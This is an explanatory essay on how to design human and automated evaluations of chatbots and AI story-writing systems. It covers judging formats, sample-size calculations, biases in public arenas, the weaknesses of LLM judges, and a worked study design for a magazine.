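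Researchers can no longer treat a failure to rate human stories above AI stories as a sign of poor judging, as Karpinska and colleagues could. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing their source. The scores differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and both favored the AI stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results also show that whether readers prefer human or AI writing now depends on who the readers are and how the model was trained. To check whether judges are paying attention, researchers can instead plant obvious flaws, for example by shuffling the paragraphs of a few stories.

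### Which format detects which difference between chatbots

Researchers evaluating conversations must also choose whether to have people judge each reply or the whole exchange. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared five evaluation formats on versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT. Smith, Hsu and colleagues expected the full version to beat three others: one with no minimum reply length, one with 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion, and one without training on conversations. The table shows how often the full version won when crowdworkers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to.

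| Format | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against no conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two finished conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| The same, with each chatbot talking to itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply from one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

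No format did best throughout. Choosing at every turn revealed the weakness of the chatbot without conversation training, probably because a senseless reply is most obvious to the person who just asked the question. The 93% overstates the full version's advantage because it is the share of conversations in which that version won more turns. The full version won only 82% of individual turns. The differences in the middle column are small, and Smith and colleagues say that general advice would need tests on many more pairs of models.

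A more sensitive format isn't always better. The side-by-side formats were best at detecting the difference in reply length, and Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing two replies together makes the longer one stand out. If readers pick it just because it is longer, the format is more sensitive to a bias.

The closest later study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), used 28 much stronger models and 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each person sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie overall and on four specific qualities. Ties made up 10% of overall judgments, compared with 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Everyday conversations may seldom test those qualities, so a researcher who wants to compare models on them needs prompts that do.

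Sending both models the same message keeps the comparison fair in one way, but a follow-up question may suit one model's previous answer better than the other's. The study also used only one format, so the pattern Smith and colleagues found remains untested on current chatbots.

### Confident mistakes

People can miss factual errors in any rating format. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of that time. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, so a single overall score can hide serious mistakes.

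In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' tone with hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings.

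The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers acted as their own experts, and they excluded refusals, which made up 3.5% of normal answers and 24% of cautious ones. Cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the difference in length can't explain why crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normal ones, while the researchers found fewer.

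Later evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't repeat the experiment. Petrova and colleagues cite Li et al. (2024), who found that people cared more about whether an answer shared their views and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced language models' judgments depended more on correctness. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to notice in fluent text. A study of chat answers therefore needs a separate accuracy check by someone with the time and sources to verify each claim. Asking ordinary judges for an accuracy score isn't enough, because other aspects of an answer can affect that score. Hosking and colleagues' workers marked answers to the wrong question as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the question.

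### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose readers compare systems X and Y and every judgment has a winner. If the systems are equally good, X's measured win rate varies around 50% with a standard error of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of judgments. A test at the usual 5% level calls the result significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance of reaching that point, the true win rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. With d as the true distance from 50%,

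d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²) = 1.96/d²

The second 1.96 matches the first only by coincidence. For a true win rate of 55%, d is 0.05 and n is about 780. For 60%, n is about 190. Halving the difference quadruples the number of judgments needed. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula, which accounts for the smaller variance of uneven splits.

| True win rate | Decisive judgments for 80% power | For 90% power |
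|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,903 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

Lee applied this formula to 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes, so 26 votes would have been enough for 90% power. But the six closest pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and their median margin of 7.2 points requires 506 votes. Models were harder to separate on other tasks. In BigCodeArena, where people compare programs, 41% of pairs were within 10 points of an even split.

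Lee also compares MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, with Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the prompts. The median margin was 28.5 points for MT-Bench and 32.1 for Chatbot Arena, and close pairs were slightly more common in MT-Bench. These figures contradict Lee's conclusion that a fixed set produces larger margins, but the two sets contain different pairs of models, so the difference may not come from the prompts. Pairs tested on both sets provide better evidence, and their win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. A fixed set of prompts may therefore give steadier results, though it covers fewer of the things people ask for.

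Lee recommends setting the budget with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In Lee's example, X wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies that the full study needs 731 judgments. That estimate is very imprecise, because the standard error with 50 judgments is 7 points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. If it is 70%, about 62 judgments are enough. If it is 50%, no number of judgments would be enough, because there is no difference to detect. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter and use the pilot to measure the tie rate and the time per judgment.

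### What public arenas measure

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena get large samples cheaply because the judges are visitors who type their own prompts. The operators turn the visitors' votes into Bradley–Terry scores, sometimes adjusted for length and formatting. Petrova and colleagues criticise such sites for relying on volunteers who don't represent the public, on very short conversations and on a single vote that doesn't show why an answer won.

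They addressed the first problem by recruiting people by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighting the results to match census data. Suppose, for example, that X wins 60% of comparisons with younger people and 45% with older people. If 80% of an arena's visitors are young, X wins 57% overall. If 30% of the population is young, the weighted figure is 49.5%, and X loses its lead. In Petrova and colleagues' data, age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. Within an age group, a model's rank differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

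Their own ranking has limits too. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, and people paid to chat may ask different things from people who need an answer.

Petrova and colleagues also cite Singh et al. (2025), who documented undisclosed private testing by companies and other practices that can distort arena rankings. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, through selection alone. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version removes this advantage.

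### Automated judges

Automated judges can read every pair, but their single scores are often too coarse to separate good answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers. When it scored each answer from 0 to 100, 60% of pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the answers directly, 4% tied. Choosing the better answer by score captured 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while direct comparison captured 61%. Both figures were raised by 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. Comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers, and Landesberg cites research in which it amplified automated judges' biases. Automated judges also sometimes reverse their choice when the order of the answers changes. *Pair Difficulty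 Matters* found these reversals mostly in close pairs, so many of them are harmless to a ranking, but they matter more when comparing two similar story writers, who will produce many close pairs.

Biases that move every verdict in one direction are a bigger problem. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the automated judge strongly favored AI stories that people had rated about the same as human-written ones. Jiang and colleagues found that automated judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. Earlier scores can also influence automated judges. When Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a random low "prior score" to the prompt in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models gave lower scores. On creative writing, the average drop was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. An automated judge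 can help weed out broken stories, but it can't replace readers for finding out which stories people enjoy.

### A study of two story-writing systems

A magazine might want to know whether its readers would prefer short stories by system X or system Y. Finding out whether X's stories are good enough to publish requires a different study.

| | Which system do readers prefer? | Are X's stories good enough to publish? |
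|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which story did you enjoy more?" | "What would you do with this story?" |
| Format | Two stories, one choice | One story, four options from "publish unchanged" to "reject" |
| Ties | "No preference", then "Which way do you lean?" | None |
| Order | Each system on the left half the time, pairs in random order | Random order, mixed with human submissions |
| Criteria | Enjoyment only; other readers judge plot and style | The decision, then any fault that rules the story out |
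| Judges | 240 of the magazine's readers | Nine of its editors |
| Size | 360 pairs, four readers each | 385 stories, three editors each |
| Main result | X's win rate | Share of stories that editors would accept |

For the first study, both systems write one story of about 450 words for each of 360 prompts, with the same word limit and plain formatting. The magazine decides that a win rate below 55% wouldn't justify switching systems, so it needs at least 783 decisive judgments. That number assumes independent judgments, but here four people read each pair and each person reads six pairs. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by roughly

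1 + (readers per pair − 1) × a + (pairs per reader − 1) × b

where a is the correlation between different readers' choices on the same pair and b is the correlation between one reader's choices on different pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues' kappas for general readers suggest a value of about 0.10 for a. With a guess of 0.05 for b, the multiplier is 1 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 1.55, so the study needs 1,214 decisive judgments. If 15% of answers are "no preference", it needs 1,428 in total, and 360 × 4 = 1,440 is just enough.

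Closer agreement between readers makes this study more expensive, because a second reader of the same pair adds less new information. With a kappa of 0.41, as among the MFA-trained readers, the multiplier is about 2.5. Giving each pair to only one reader would cut the total to about 1,150 judgments, but the magazine would need 1,150 pairs and couldn't tell whether readers disagree about individual stories. At about five minutes per pair, 1,440 judgments take 120 hours, which costs £1,080 at the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid.

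Each reader also gets one pair in which one story's paragraphs are shuffled. The researchers decide beforehand how to treat readers who prefer the shuffled story. A week later, 60 readers judge their pairs again with the sides swapped, which shows how much of the disagreement between readers comes from differences in taste.

The main analysis counts wins, losses and ties and calculates X's share of the decided comparisons. If X wins 56% of 1,224 decisive judgments, the standard error, including the correction, is 1.8 points and the 95% interval runs from 52.5% to 59.5%. Readers probably prefer X, but the magazine can't be sure that the lead reaches its 55% threshold. A regression can then look for patterns behind the average:

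log-odds of choosing X = m + prompt + reader + side + length difference

The term m is X's average lead. If the reader terms vary widely, some people consistently prefer X and others Y, and the magazine could check whether age or favorite genre explains the split. If the prompt terms vary widely, X may be better at ghost stories and Y at comedy. The researchers should publish m with and without the length term.

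None of this would show whether X's stories are publishable. For that, editors read one story at a time and choose "publish unchanged", "publish after light editing", "rewrite" or "reject". A story passes if at least two of its three editors choose one of the first two options. Estimating the share that pass to within five points takes up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 385 stories

More editors per story would make each decision steadier, but they can't make up for having too few stories. Y is needed only if the magazine is considering it too.

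The editors also read 50 human stories that the magazine has published and 50 that it rejected, without being told which are which. If they would accept only 60% of the published ones, a 55% pass rate for X is close to the magazine's real standard. Rare faults need a separate count. If the editors find no plagiarism in 300 stories, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The two studies can easily point in different directions. X might beat Y in 56% of comparisons while only 10% of its stories pass.
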